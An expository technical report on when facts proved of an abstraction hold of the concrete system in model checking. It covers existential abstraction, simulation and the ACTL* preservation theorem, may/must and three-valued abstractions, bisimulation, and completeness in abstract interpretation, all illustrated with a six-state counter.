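# When facts proved of an abstraction hold of the real system, and what this means for claims about neural networks

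## What does it mean for a fact about an abstraction to hold of the real system?

In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a program or machine behaves, an abstraction is a smaller, simpler system that stands in for the original, called the concrete system. Engineers prove a fact about the abstraction and then claim it for the concrete system, because most concrete systems are too large to examine directly. A program with ten variables, each able to hold a thousand values, has 10³⁰ possible states, and the number grows exponentially as designers add variables and components. This growth, called the state explosion problem, is a serious obstacle for model checking, which automatically searches a system's states for violations of a requirement. Grumberg's *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking* describes abstraction as a way to hide details that might be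 irrelevant to the property under study.

Inferring that a fact about an abstraction also holds of the real system is sometimes invalid. Researchers who study neural networks make this inference when they prove a bound for a simplified network and claim it for the trained one, or when they explain a network's behaviour by a small subset of its parts. In a simpler setting, where a system is a set of states with transitions between them, computer scientists worked out the exact conditions under which the inference is valid.

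### Transition systems and abstraction maps

The usual mathematical model is a transition system. *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement* (Piribauer and Zschuppe, 2026) defines a transition system as a set of states, a relation that lists which state can follow which, a set of initial states, and a labelling function that attaches to each state the basic statements true of it, such as "x = 3" or "the door is open". Every state must have at least one successor, so the system can always take another step. A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts at an initial state and follows the relation at each step. Most facts that matter in verification are about runs. "No run reaches an error" is a universal fact because it covers all runs, while "some run reaches an error" is an existential one.

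Suppose a counter has six states, 0 to 5. It starts at 0 and adds 2 modulo 6 at each step, so 4 goes to 0 and 5 goes to 1. Its only run cycles through 0, 2 and 4 forever. States 1, 3 and 5 and the steps out of them are still part of the system, though the run never reaches them.

An abstraction map is a function that sends each concrete state to the abstract state that stands for it. Let the map send 0, 1 and 2 to an abstract state A, 3 to B, and 4 and 5 to C. The concrete states sent to the same abstract state form a block, such as {0, 1, 2} for A. The initial abstract state is A because the map sends the initial concrete state, 0, to A. An abstract step goes from one block to another whenever at least one concrete state in the first has a step into the second. Grumberg calls this existential abstraction, and *Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*,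 describes it as the abstraction most widely used in practice.

| Counter state | Next state | Abstract step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | A to A |
| 1 | 3 | A to B |
| 2 | 4 | A to C |
| 3 | 5 | B to C |
| 4 | 0 | C to A |
| 5 | 1 | C to A |

The map turns six concrete steps into five abstract ones. The counter is deterministic, but its abstraction has three possible next steps from A. This is because the map discards whether the counter holds 0, 1 or 2, and those values lead to three different blocks.

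Nobody could draw up such a table for a system with 10³⁰ states, and if someone could, they wouldn't need the abstraction. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, constructed the abstract model of a program without ever examining the full model, and tried the method on several examples, including a pipelined arithmetic circuit. In Grumberg's account, you write the program as a logical formula that relates the current values of the variables to their next values, then derive from it a formula over the abstract values. Computing the derived formula exactly can take a lot of time and memory. A transformation that needs less computation gives a model with the same abstract states and possibly some extra steps. Systems with infinitely many states also present another problem. Meseguer, Palomino and Martí-Oliet, in *Equational Abstractions*, note that the exact abstract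 step relation is in general only recursively enumerable, so a program can confirm any abstract step that exists but may search forever for one that does not. For these reasons, the abstractions people use often have more steps than the existential rule requires.

### Over- and under-approximation

Those extra steps do not affect the main guarantee, which is that every run of the concrete system corresponds to a run of the abstraction. For example, replacing each state in the counter's run 0, 2, 4, 0, 2, 4 with its block gives A, A, C, A, A, C. Every move in the second sequence is an abstract step, because the existential rule adds an abstract step for each concrete one. The same argument works for any run of any system, and adding further abstract steps cannot remove a run. An abstraction that allows every behaviour of the concrete system, and possibly more, is an over-approximation. The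 counter's abstraction does allow more, since it can stay in A forever or go from A to B to C and back to A, and the counter does neither.

An under-approximation allows only behaviours that the concrete system has, though it may miss some. It replaces "at least one" with "every", so an abstract step goes from one block to another only if every concrete state in the first block has a step into the second. Abstract steps then chain together, because a run can take the next abstract step from whatever concrete state it has reached. Under the existential rule, the state a run reaches may not be the one that can continue. In the counter, the step from B to C remains because 3 goes to 5, and the step from C to A remains because 4 and 5 both step into A. All three steps out of A disappear. Since the under-approximation starts at A, it cannot take any step, which makes it correct but nearly useless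 for this particular map.

Some abstract models include both sets of steps. Piribauer and Zschuppe mention models with "may" transitions for the over-approximation and "must" transitions for the under-approximation. Grumberg builds a similar mixed model, using the over-approximation to check claims about all runs and the under-approximation to check claims that some run exists.

Merging states into blocks is a special case of a construction from abstract interpretation, the theory of program analysis that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977. The construction uses two maps, α and γ. α takes a set of concrete states to an abstract description of that set, and γ takes a description back to the set of all concrete states it covers. Sets are ordered by inclusion and descriptions by precision. In Grumberg's definition, the two maps form a Galois connection if both are defined everywhere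 and respect these orders, if γ(α(X)) contains X for every set X of concrete states, and if α(γ(a)) is at least as precise as a for every description a. For the counter, let a description be a set of blocks. Then α takes {0, 2, 4} to {A, C}, and γ takes {A, C} back to {0, 1, 2, 4, 5}. This larger set adds 1 and 5 but still contains 0, 2 and 4, so whatever holds of all its states holds of those three. The construction is more flexible than a division into blocks because two descriptions may cover overlapping sets of states.

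### One fact that transfers and one that does not

In the abstraction, the only step out of C leads to A, so the next state after C is always in A. For the counter, this means that the value after 4 or 5 is always 0, 1 or 2. The table confirms this, since 4 goes to 0 and 5 goes to 1, but it also follows from the abstraction alone. If 4 or 5 had a step to a value outside A, the existential rule would have added an abstract step from C to a block other than A, and there is none. The value after 4 is always 0, but the abstraction cannot express this stronger fact.

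The claim "3 can be reached" is true in the abstraction but false in the counter. It is true in the abstraction because B contains only 3 and the abstraction can step directly from its initial state A to B. That step exists because A has every step that any of its members has, and one of its members, 1, steps to 3. But the counter starts at 0, which is also in A, and never holds 1.

This failure can also occur in larger systems with more than one run. Piribauer and Zschuppe give the example of a system that raises or lowers a number x by 1 at each step. In a coarse abstraction of this system, some sequence of three steps ends with x = 0. A finer abstraction has no such sequence, so the system has none either, because every run of the system also appears in the finer abstraction.

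Unreachability does transfer from the abstraction to the real system. *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, by Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, states that for abstractions of this type, if an abstract state is unreachable, so is every concrete state in its block, but an abstract state can be reachable even when no concrete state in its block is. If the abstraction had offered no route to B, that would have proved that the counter never reaches 3. A finer map, which splits some of the blocks, can supply such a proof. In general, universal facts proved of an over-approximation hold of the real system, but existential facts may not. A theorem establishes this rule under certain conditions.

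### Preservation and reflection

A map from a concrete system to an abstraction preserves a fact if its truth in the concrete system guarantees its truth in the abstraction, and reflects a fact if its truth in the abstraction guarantees its truth in the concrete system. *Reflection and preservation of properties in coalgebraic (bi)simulations* (Fábregas, Palomino and de Frutos Escrig, 2024) defines both terms for a relation between the states of two systems. If the relation links state a to state b, it preserves a property when the property's truth at a implies the truth of the translated property at b, and reflects a property when the property's truth at b implies the truth of the translated property at a. Meseguer and colleagues also use "reflects" for the direction from abstract to concrete. Verification by abstraction depends on reflection, since the proof is about the abstraction and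 the claim is about the concrete system.

Researchers in model checking mostly use the word "preservation" for this same direction, from the abstraction to the real system, which will eventually confuse a newcomer who reads both literatures. Dams and colleagues write that abstraction aims to produce a smaller model such that, if some property holds for it, "it also holds for the concrete model", and they call this implication "(weak) preservation". *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021), which applies the method to Petri nets (diagrams of concurrent processes), includes a lemma that a simulation relation "preserves" a class of universal properties, and there too the implication runs from the abstract structure to the concrete one.

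The clash can make a correct sentence look false. The handbook chapter's statement that existential abstraction preserves universal properties is right in the model checkers' sense but wrong in the directional sense. For example, "no run ever reaches 3" is a universal property that is true of the counter but false of its abstraction. From here on, this report uses "preservation" and "reflection" in the directional sense.

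In model checking, reflection is called weak preservation. Strong preservation covers both directions, so a fact holds of the abstraction exactly when it holds of the concrete system. Dams and colleagues explain that strong preservation for a set of properties allows an abstraction to merge two states only if they agree on every property in the set, which limits how far the system can shrink. Reflection alone permits much coarser abstractions, but Grumberg notes that when a property fails in the abstraction, no conclusion about the original system follows.

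### Negation

A map reflects a fact exactly when it preserves the fact's negation. Reflecting P means that whenever P is true of the abstraction, it is true of the concrete system. Equivalently, whenever P is false of the concrete system, it is false of the abstraction, which means that the map preserves not-P. For example, the counter's map reflects "4 and 5 are both unreachable", so it must preserve "4 or 5 can be reached". The counter does reach 4, and the abstraction has a step from A to C, as required.

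The argument works only if "not-P" means that P fails, but a formula about runs and its negation can both fail at the same state. In linear temporal logic, a formal language for facts about runs, such as that something always or eventually happens, a state satisfies a formula when every run from that state does. Meseguer and colleagues use this definition. A state therefore satisfies not-P only if every run from it violates P, which is a stronger condition than P failing on some run. Let P be "the run enters B at some point". In the abstraction, one run from A alternates between A and C forever, so A does not satisfy P. Another run goes from A to B, so A does not satisfy not-P either.

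The two readings agree for the counter itself, because it has only one run, which satisfies either P or not-P. They can differ for the abstraction because merging the states created extra runs, so someone used to reasoning about deterministic programs may wrongly treat them as equivalent there. Whether the fact transfers depends on the reading. If every abstract run satisfied not-P, the counter's run would too, because it has a counterpart among the abstract runs. "Not every run satisfies not-P" is an existential claim, that some run satisfies P. It is true of the abstraction because of the run through B, but false of the counter.

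### Labels and the limits of what an abstraction can express

We can ask whether a fact about an abstraction holds of the concrete system only after translating it into a fact about that system. So far the translation has been easy because every statement has been about blocks. For example, "in C" means "x is 4 or 5". But "x = 4" is true of one member of C and false of the other, so it has no truth value at C. We can express "x = 3" in the abstraction only because 3 has its own block. If 3 were moved into C, making the block {3, 4, 5}, we could no longer use the abstraction to ask whether the counter reaches 3. We could ask only whether it reaches some value from 3 to 5, which it does, at 4.

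For this reason, states that are merged must have the same labels. Piribauer and Zschuppe build this requirement into their definition of an abstraction, in which each abstract state must have the same label as every concrete state that the map sends to it. *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation* has an equivalent condition for partitions, namely that the partition into blocks must be at least as fine as the partition by labels. Grumberg instead chooses the map first and then relabels the concrete system, so that its labels mention only abstract values, such as "the abstract value of x is C", and cannot express finer distinctions.

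*Equational Abstractions* is more permissive. It lets states with different labels merge, and the merged state keeps only the labels that all its members share, so a missing label may still hold of some members. Suppose each counter state is labelled with its value, from "x = 0" to "x = 5". B then keeps "x = 3", while A and C keep no labels. Because "x = 4" appears nowhere in the abstraction, a careless reader could conclude that the counter never holds 4, although it does after two steps. The paper's theorem rules out this inference. It guarantees that linear-time formulas without negation that hold of the abstraction also hold of the real system, but it covers formulas with negation, such as "x is never 4", only if merged states have identical labels.

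C lacks the label "x = 4" because not all its members equal 4, but this doesn't mean that they all differ from 4. Grumberg separates the two cases with explicit negative labels, so that a block carries "x ≠ 4" only if every member differs from 4. With those labels, A and B both carry "x ≠ 4", and C carries neither "x = 4" nor "x ≠ 4". The abstraction then doesn't determine whether the counter ever holds 4.

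## Which facts proved of an over-approximation hold of the concrete system?

A theorem shows that universal facts transfer from an over-approximation to the concrete system, but its proof needs a more exact condition than "allows every behaviour". In 1971 Robin Milner supplied that condition, called simulation, which compares two systems one step at a time.

### Simulation

An abstraction simulates a concrete system when there is a simulation relation between them, which pairs concrete states with abstract states. Grumberg's survey lists three conditions for such a relation. Every initial concrete state must be paired with an initial abstract state. Paired states must have the same labels. Finally, if a concrete state s is paired with an abstract state a, then for every state t that s can step to, a must be able to step to some abstract state paired with t.

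For the counter, the relation pairs each number with its block, and each number's label is its block's name, so paired states have the same label. The initial state 0 is paired with A, which is also initial. The condition on steps follows from the existential rule, and any extra abstract steps only add ways to match a concrete step.

Veith's *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction* presents simulation as a game between two players, Spoiler and Duplicator. Spoiler moves in one system, and Duplicator must answer in the other with a step to a state that has the same labels. Duplicator loses if no such step exists and wins if the game goes on forever. If Spoiler plays on the counter and Duplicator on its abstraction, Duplicator always has an answer, so the abstraction simulates the counter. If they swap systems, Spoiler can move from A to B while Duplicator is at 0. Duplicator can then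 step only to 2, which is in A, so Duplicator loses and the counter does not simulate the abstraction.

### Universal and existential formulas

To say which facts simulation carries over, we usually state them in CTL*, a temporal logic that combines the labels using "and", "or", operators that describe a single run, and quantifiers over runs.

Five operators describe a single run. "Next p" means that p holds at the run's second state. "Eventually p" means that p holds at some state, and "always p" that it holds at every state. "p until q" means that q holds at some state and p holds at every state before it. "p releases q" means that q holds up to and including the first state where p holds, or forever if p never does. Release expresses the negation of until, since "p until q" fails exactly when "not-p releases not-q" holds.

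Two phrases range over runs, "on every run from this state" and "on some run from this state", and a formula can nest them. One of Grumberg's examples, "in every state on every run, some continuation reaches a reset state", nests the second inside the first.

ACTL*, the universal fragment, allows only "on every run", and ECTL*, the existential fragment, allows only "on some run". In both, negation can appear only directly in front of a label. Linear temporal logic, whose formulas have one "on every run" at the front and no other such phrase, is part of ACTL*, so any result that holds for all of ACTL* also covers linear-time facts.

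The restriction on negation matters because "not every run" means "some run". An "if" negates its condition, so "if every run makes a request, then every run receives a grant" is equivalent to "some run never makes a request, or every run receives a grant". The sentence therefore falls outside ACTL*, even though both halves are about every run. By contrast, "whenever there is a request, every run from there receives a grant" is in ACTL*, because it negates only the label "request".

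Dams, Gerth and Grumberg, in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, classify facts as universal or existential and, separately, as safety or liveness. A safety fact requires something to hold all the time, and a liveness fact requires something to happen eventually. "No run reaches an error" is a universal safety fact, and "every run eventually receives a grant" is a universal liveness fact. The simulation theorem covers both.

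### The theorem and its proof

If an abstraction simulates a concrete system, every ACTL* formula true of the abstraction is also true of the concrete system. Clarke and colleagues proved this for abstraction maps, taking ACTL*, the universal fragment of CTL*, from earlier work by Grumberg and Long. *Property Preserving Abstractions for the Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Loiseaux, Graf, Sifakis and colleagues, 1995) treats the same question for the modal μ-calculus, which can express everything in CTL*.

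Suppose a concrete run violates a linear-time fact. The condition on steps lets us match this run step by step, starting from the partner of its first state, to get an abstract run with the same labels at every position. A linear-time fact depends only on the labels along a run, so the abstract run violates it too. Hence, if no abstract run violates the fact, no concrete run does.

Formulas that nest "on every run" need a proof by induction, from smaller formulas to larger ones. The claim to prove is that whatever is true at an abstract state is true at each of its concrete partners, and whatever is true of an abstract run is true of every concrete run it matches.

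The claim holds for a label or a negated label because partners have identical labels. "And", "or" and the five run operators contain no negation, so a formula built with them carries over if its parts do. For instance, if "p until q" holds on the abstract run, then q holds at some position and p at all earlier ones, and the same is true at the same positions on the concrete run.

The remaining case is "on every run". Suppose "on every run, p" is true at an abstract state a, and let s be a concrete partner of a. Any run from s matches some abstract run from a. Since p is true of every run from a, it is true of that abstract run, and by the induction hypothesis it is also true of the run from s. This holds for every run from s, so "on every run, p" is true at s.

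The same argument fails for "on some run". If p is true of some run from a, that run may match no run from s, because the condition on steps requires every concrete step to have a matching abstract step, but not the reverse. In the counter's abstraction, for example, some run from A goes to B, but no run from 0 corresponds to it.

### Why matching runs is not enough

An abstraction may have a counterpart for every run of the concrete system and still not simulate the system. Veith illustrates this with two vending machines. In one, the customer inserts a coin and can then get Pepsi or Coke. In the other, the coin leads to one of two states, one offering only Pepsi and the other only Coke. We assume that both machines then return to waiting.

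The two machines have the same runs if we look only at labels, so they agree on every linear-time fact. But the universal fact "after any coin, either every next state is Pepsi or every next state is Coke" is true of the machine with two coin states and false of the machine with one. Someone who took the machine with two coin states as an abstraction of the other because it has all the same runs would draw a false conclusion. Requiring the abstraction to simulate the other machine prevents this error, because neither of the two coin states can match both steps of the single coin state. For linear-time facts, containment of runs suffices.

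### Systems that stop

The theorem also needs every state to have a successor. Suppose the counter halts at 4. With the same map and blocks, the abstraction does not change, because 5 still steps to 1, which keeps C connected to A. In the abstraction, every visit to C leads back to A, but the halting counter reaches 4 and never returns to A.

Clarke and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every terminal state a step to itself. If state 4 has such a step, the existential rule adds a step from C to C. The abstraction then has a run that stays in C forever, so the false proof no longer works.

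Dams and colleagues observe that liveness has "an existential character". A claim that something will eventually happen on every run depends on the unstated assumption that the system can keep moving, and therefore that certain steps exist. An over-approximation cannot establish this, because it may include steps that the concrete system lacks. For the same reason, Clarke and colleagues point out, proving that a system never deadlocks requires proving a stronger universal fact about progress.

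### The theorem in use

One program that Clarke and colleagues checked multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. They replaced the second factor and the output with their remainders modulo a number m, but kept the first factor in full because its bits determine when the program adds. They checked a universal fact: whenever the program is waiting and receives a request, every run eventually signals completion, and at that moment either the overflow flag is on or the output has the same remainder modulo m as the true product.

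They checked this for m = 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, in just under 30 minutes of computing time on a Sun 4 workstation. Checking the same formulas on the multiplier without abstraction was impractical. No two of the five numbers share a factor, and their product is 110,880, which is more than the 65,536 values that the output can take. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the five remainders together therefore determine the output exactly. So a few facts about small systems established that the program multiplies correctly whenever it does not report an overflow.

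That last condition leaves a gap, since a program that always reported an overflow would pass all of these checks. The theorem guarantees that the proved fact is true of the program, but the engineer still has to judge whether it is the fact that matters. Clarke and colleagues closed most of the gap with a different abstraction, which replaces each number with the count of binary digits needed to write it. If the counts for the two factors add up to 16 or less, the program must not report an overflow, and if they add up to 18 or more, it must. At 17 either answer could be right, depending on the factors, so they left that case out of the specification. This check took less than a minute.

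### Existential facts travel the other way

Existential facts that hold of the concrete system also hold of an over-approximation, so whatever some concrete run does, some abstract run does too. Grumberg derives this from the theorem, using the fact that the negation of an existential formula is universal.

The counter's run 0, 2, 4 reaches C, so "some run reaches C" is true of the counter. The matching abstract run A, A, C makes it true of the abstraction too. But a claim of this kind can be true of the abstraction and false of the counter, as "some run reaches B" is.

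If an existential claim is false of an over-approximation, it is also false of the concrete system. For example, no run of the abstraction steps directly from C to B, so no run of the counter does either. But finding a run of the abstraction in which a request occurs doesn't show that a request can occur in the concrete system, because the abstraction may allow runs that the system doesn't.

Universal facts, by contrast, can be true of the concrete system and false of its abstraction. "Every run visits C again and again" is true of the counter but false of its abstraction, in which a run can stay in A forever. Grumberg (2022), in *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, gives the example of a traffic light. If the abstraction merges green and yellow into a single state "go", it has a run that never returns to red, though the real light always does. Veith uses the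 same light to show that a different fact does transfer: the light is in a state other than red again and again.

Mixed facts, which use both phrases, do not transfer in either direction. "From every reachable state, some run reaches B" is true of the abstraction but false of the counter. "Every run reaches a state in C that has some step into A" is true of the counter, which always gets to 4 and can go from there to 0, but false of the abstraction because of the run that stays in A.

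### Must-steps

The steps of the under-approximation are must-steps, which every state in a block can take, so the concrete system is certain to have them. The steps of an existential abstraction are may-steps, which at least one state in the block can take. Two of the counter's five may-steps, B to C and C to A, are also must-steps.

The simulation theorem applies to the under-approximation with the roles reversed. Every member of a block has a real step matching each must-step from that block, so the concrete system simulates the abstraction. Universal facts true of the concrete system therefore hold of the abstraction, and existential facts true of the abstraction hold of the concrete system.

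The must-steps from B to C and from C to A imply that some run from 3 enters C and then A. This is true of the counter, where 3 goes to 5 and 5 goes to 1. The must-steps also imply that from both 4 and 5, some run enters A at the next step. They imply nothing of interest about the counter's actual run, which starts in A, because no must-step leaves A.

A finer map splits A into {0}, {1} and {2}. There is then a must-step from {0} to {2} and another from {2} to C. These two steps prove that the counter reaches 4 or 5.

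A finite chain of must-steps is enough to show that a state can be reached, because the concrete system can always continue after it. Showing that some run stays within a set of states forever takes an infinite chain. With the coarse map, the under-approximation starts in A and has no must-step from there. This does not show that a run stays in A forever, since the counter leaves A after two steps.

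### Three answers

In 1988, Larsen and Thomsen introduced systems with both kinds of step. Abstract interpretation had long dealt mainly with universal safety facts, and Dams and colleagues extended it with two abstract step relations, one for universal facts and one for existential facts. With both relations, every μ-calculus formula that is true of the abstraction is also true of the concrete system, including formulas that mix universal and existential claims.

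The fact "from every reachable state, some run returns to A" has the same form as Grumberg's example about the reset state. May-steps from A lead to all three blocks, so the check has to cover every block that might be reachable. Must-steps alone would have missed B and C, since none of them leaves A. Must-steps do show that a return is possible, because they lead from B to C and from C to A, and a run in A is already there. The fact is therefore true of the abstraction, and so of the counter. In general, a path of may-steps back to A would not be enough to show this, because the concrete system might not be able to take it.

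When the two kinds of step disagree, the abstraction does not settle the question. *Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) introduced a semantics with a third value, which means "unknown whether true or false". In its models, some labels can be unknown. Later versions also allow unknown steps, and *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking* (Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik) gives the rules for a step that is true, maybe or absent.

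The rules come from Kleene's three-valued logic, which ranks its values from lowest to highest as false, unknown, true. "And" takes the lower of two values and "or" takes the higher. Negation swaps true and false and leaves unknown unchanged. A must-step has the value true, any other may-step is unknown, and a missing step is false. Each step contributes the lower of its own value and the value of p in the state it leads to, and "some next state satisfies p" takes the highest of these results.

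"3 can be reached" is the same as "B can be reached". We compute its value at each block by starting with the value of "we are in B" there, then allowing one more step in each round until the values stop changing.

| Steps allowed | Value at A | Value at B | Value at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false |
| 1 | unknown | true | false |
| 2 | unknown | true | unknown |
| 3 | unknown | true | unknown |

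After one round, A gets the value unknown, because only some members of A have a step to B. C gets the same value a round later by way of A. The counter starts in A, so the answer is unknown. "C can be reached" also comes out unknown, although the counter does reach 4 and never reaches 3. The abstraction has lost the information needed to tell these cases apart, and the third value prevents a conclusion that the abstraction can't support. An over-approximation alone would have given the answer "true" for both.

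Grumberg says the method preserves both truth and falsity, in the model checkers' sense, for full temporal logic. An answer of "true" or "false" holds of the concrete system, while "unknown" means the abstraction is too coarse. The method needs non-standard definitions and its own checking algorithms, but she concludes that the extra power is worth the effort. Godefroid (2013), in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, makes the stronger claim that an abstraction with both kinds of step can prove or disprove any temporal fact with the same amount of computation as a traditional over-approximation, which can only prove universal ones.

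*Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) shows that a three-valued check reduces to two ordinary ones, which makes it more plausible that it takes little extra computation. The pessimistic check resolves every uncertainty against the formula, and the optimistic check resolves every uncertainty in its favour. The formula is true if it passes the pessimistic check, false if it fails the optimistic one, and unknown otherwise. For "B can be reached", the pessimistic check uses only must-steps and answers no, while the optimistic check uses the may-steps and answers yes, so the result is unknown.

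### The valid directions

| Kind of fact | May-steps only (over-approximation) | Must-steps only (under-approximation) | Both kinds of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, such as "no run reaches 3" | If true of the abstraction, true of the concrete system | If true of the concrete system, true of the abstraction | "True" and "false" both hold of the concrete system |
| Existential, such as "some run reaches 3" | If true of the concrete system, true of the abstraction | If true of the abstraction, true of the concrete system | "True" and "false" both hold of the concrete system |
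| Mixed, such as "from every reachable state, some run returns to A" | Neither direction | Neither direction | "True" and "false" both hold of the concrete system |

Each conditional also holds in reverse with "false" in place of "true". For example, a universal fact that fails in an under-approximation also fails in the concrete system, so must-steps can expose a real error. The rows cover only facts that temporal formulas of this kind can express, which excludes hyperproperties, such as the claim that a program's output never reveals a secret. For both directions to hold in all three rows without any "unknown", the abstraction must satisfy bisimulation, a stricter condition than simulation.

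### Why some true facts stay unknown

The last column of the table helps only when the answer is "true" or "false", and existential facts can be hard to settle. Nejati and colleagues discuss a short program that starts with a positive number x. It adds 5 if x is greater than 5 and 10 otherwise, then enters an endless loop that sets x to −1 if x is odd and adds 1 if x is even. The question is whether x can become zero or negative. It always becomes negative, because the loop sets an odd number to −1 and makes an even number odd first.

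With an abstraction that records only the program's position and whether x is positive, the answer is "unknown". Inside the loop, odd numbers go to −1 in one step but even numbers need two, so the step out of the positive block is not a must-step. Splitting the blocks into odd and even numbers solves this problem inside the loop, but the answer is still "unknown". An odd starting number may become even, as 7 becomes 12, or stay odd, as 1 becomes 11, so neither step into the loop is a must-step, even though x is certain to fall below zero either way. The answer becomes "true" only after a further split by whether x is greater than 5.

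The counter has the same defect. With the original map, the must-step from C to A shows that every number in C has a next state of at most 2. If we split A into {0, 2} and {1}, neither new block can be reached in one step from every member of C, because 4 steps to 0 and 5 steps to 1. The single must-step becomes two may-steps, so the fact that was true in the coarser abstraction is unknown in the finer one, even though both new blocks contain only numbers up to 2. Refinement cannot lose universal facts in this way when the over-approximation is exact.

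*The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (Dams and Namjoshi, 2004) traces this to a general limitation by showing that the abstraction frameworks of the time were inherently incomplete for existential and mixed facts. It proposes a complete framework, which adds a way to "focus" an abstract state into a set of more precise ones. In the counter, focusing would record that every member of C steps into {0, 2} or {1} without specifying which, and this is enough for the proof.

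Nejati and colleagues instead relax the definition of a must-step. They allow one whenever every member of a block can reach the target block after some number of steps, with the intermediate states still in the starting block. The coarsest abstraction is then enough for the program above, since every positive number in the loop falls below zero in one or two steps. However, facts about the next state no longer transfer, because one abstract step may stand for many concrete ones. The method also settles questions that ordinary splitting cannot, such as whether a program that subtracts 1 from x forever eventually reaches zero from every positive start. It does, but larger starts take longer, so the number of steps has no upper limit. Nejati and colleagues note that no finite number of refinements gives a conclusive answer in the standard three-valued framework, while their method gives one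 with two states.

Some unknowns come from Kleene's rules and not from the abstraction. At C, for example, both "x = 4" and "x ≠ 4" are unknown, so the rule for "or" makes "x = 4 or x ≠ 4" unknown, though it is true of every number. Bruns and Godefroid remove such cases with a sharper semantics, which returns "unknown" only if the missing details could be filled in one way that makes the formula true and in another that makes it false. This semantics gives more definite answers but is harder to compute. If an abstraction leaves every detail unspecified, computing the answer requires deciding whether any system at all satisfies the formula, which in the worst case takes far more work than checking a single model.

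## When do an abstraction and the concrete system agree on every fact?

An abstraction and the concrete system agree on every fact, including existential and mixed ones, when each matches the steps of the other. Simulation requires this matching in only one direction.

### Bisimulation

A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems that meets the conditions for simulation in both directions at once. If two states are related, each step from one must have a matching step from the other, and the two steps must lead to related states. Two systems are bisimilar if such a relation links them. In the game of Spoiler and Duplicator, Spoiler may now switch systems before every move.

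A simpler test works for abstraction maps. Dams and colleagues call a block stable if all its members have the same labels and can step into the same blocks. If every block is stable, each may-step is also a must-step, and the existential abstraction is bisimilar to the concrete system. In the counter's original map, C is stable because 4 and 5 both step into A. A is not stable because 0 steps into A, 1 into B and 2 into C.

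Bisimilar systems satisfy the same CTL* formulas. The proof uses the same induction as the simulation theorem, but shows that a formula holds at a state exactly when it holds at the state's partner. The earlier proof failed for "on some run", but this one works because every run of the abstraction has a counterpart in the concrete system. Negation can appear anywhere, since partners that agree on p also agree on not-p. Conversely, in finite systems, states that satisfy the same CTL formulas are bisimilar.

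Two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Suppose that after a coin, one vending machine always offers both Pepsi and Coke, while another goes either to a state that offers both or to a state that offers only Pepsi. Each machine simulates the other, because the state with both drinks can match whatever the Pepsi-only state does. The machines therefore agree on all universal facts and on all existential ones. But "some next state leads only to Pepsi" is true of the second machine when it is waiting for a coin, and false of the first. A bisimulation would have to pair the Pepsi-only state with the first machine's state that offers both drinks, but the Pepsi-only state cannot match a step to Coke.

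### What an exact abstraction can leave out

If we remove all labels from 0, 2 and 4, the states the counter visits, and merge them into one block, the abstraction is a single state with a step to itself. The block is stable because each of its states steps back into it. The abstraction is therefore bisimilar to the reachable part of the counter and agrees with it on every CTL* formula, but it does not record which value the counter holds.

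Without labels, any system in which every state has a successor is bisimilar to a single state with a step to itself. This agreement is trivial, because every formula is then equivalent to "true" or "false". An abstraction can agree with the concrete system only on facts that the labels and the logic can express.

If we label the three states "even", the merged block is still stable. Its only run is always even, so the counter is always even and never reaches 3. We could not prove this using the abstraction with blocks A, B and C. If we instead give 4 its own label, we have to split the block, separating 4 because of its label and then 2 because it steps to 4 and 0 does not. The exact abstraction then has as many states as the counter visits.

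Ignoring 1, 3 and 5 is valid here. Dams and colleagues prove that splitting an unreachable block produces only unreachable blocks, so an algorithm may discard such blocks as soon as it finds them. They expect this to save considerable time and memory in practice, though the worst case stays the same.

### Strong preservation for a language

If an abstraction strongly preserves a language of formulas, it can put two states in the same block only when every formula in the language has the same truth value in both. The limit on merging states therefore depends on the language.

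To preserve every CTL formula, an abstraction can merge only bisimilar states. The same is true for CTL*, although CTL* can express more. Preserving only ACTL*, the universal fragment of CTL*, allows more merging, because two states need only simulate each other, a relation called simulation equivalence. Dams and colleagues compare the two conditions on a system with six states, five of which are labelled p. Splitting blocks of states until they are stable, which gives the bisimulation classes, leaves five blocks. Splitting only where some universal formula separates two states leaves four.

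When only one formula matters, their second algorithm splits states according to the parts of that formula and usually produces a much smaller model, though not always the smallest possible. It can also stop as soon as the universal formula becomes true of the model, because the model over-approximates the system at every stage.

### Completeness in abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation has its own notion of exactness, which concerns computations instead of formulas. Take an operation f on sets of concrete values, and let α and γ translate between sets and descriptions as before. The best abstract version of f, written f♯, goes from a description to the set it covers, applies f, and describes the result, so f♯(a) = α(f(γ(a))). It is always sound, meaning that f♯(α(X)) covers everything in f(X). The abstraction is complete for f if, for every set X,

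α(f(X)) = f♯(α(X)).

Computing first and then abstracting gives the same description as abstracting first and then computing, so abstracting first loses only the information that α would discard from the final result.

Suppose the descriptions record only the sign of an integer: "zero", "zero or less", "zero or more" and "any integer", plus one for the empty set. Multiplication is complete for these descriptions. For example, the product of −1 and 1 is −1, described as "zero or less", and multiplying the factors' descriptions, "zero or less" and "zero or more", also gives "zero or less". The same holds for all integers because the sign of a product depends only on the signs of its factors. *Incompleteness of States w.r.t. Traces in Model Checking* uses multiplication as its example of completeness.

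Addition is not complete. The sum of −1 and 1 is 0, which is described as "zero". But adding their descriptions, "zero or less" and "zero or more", gives "any integer", since the signs alone do not determine which number is larger in absolute value. A different rule for adding signs would not help, because if any abstract version of an operation satisfies the equation, the best one does. Completeness therefore depends on the choice of descriptions, and fixing the problem requires finer ones.

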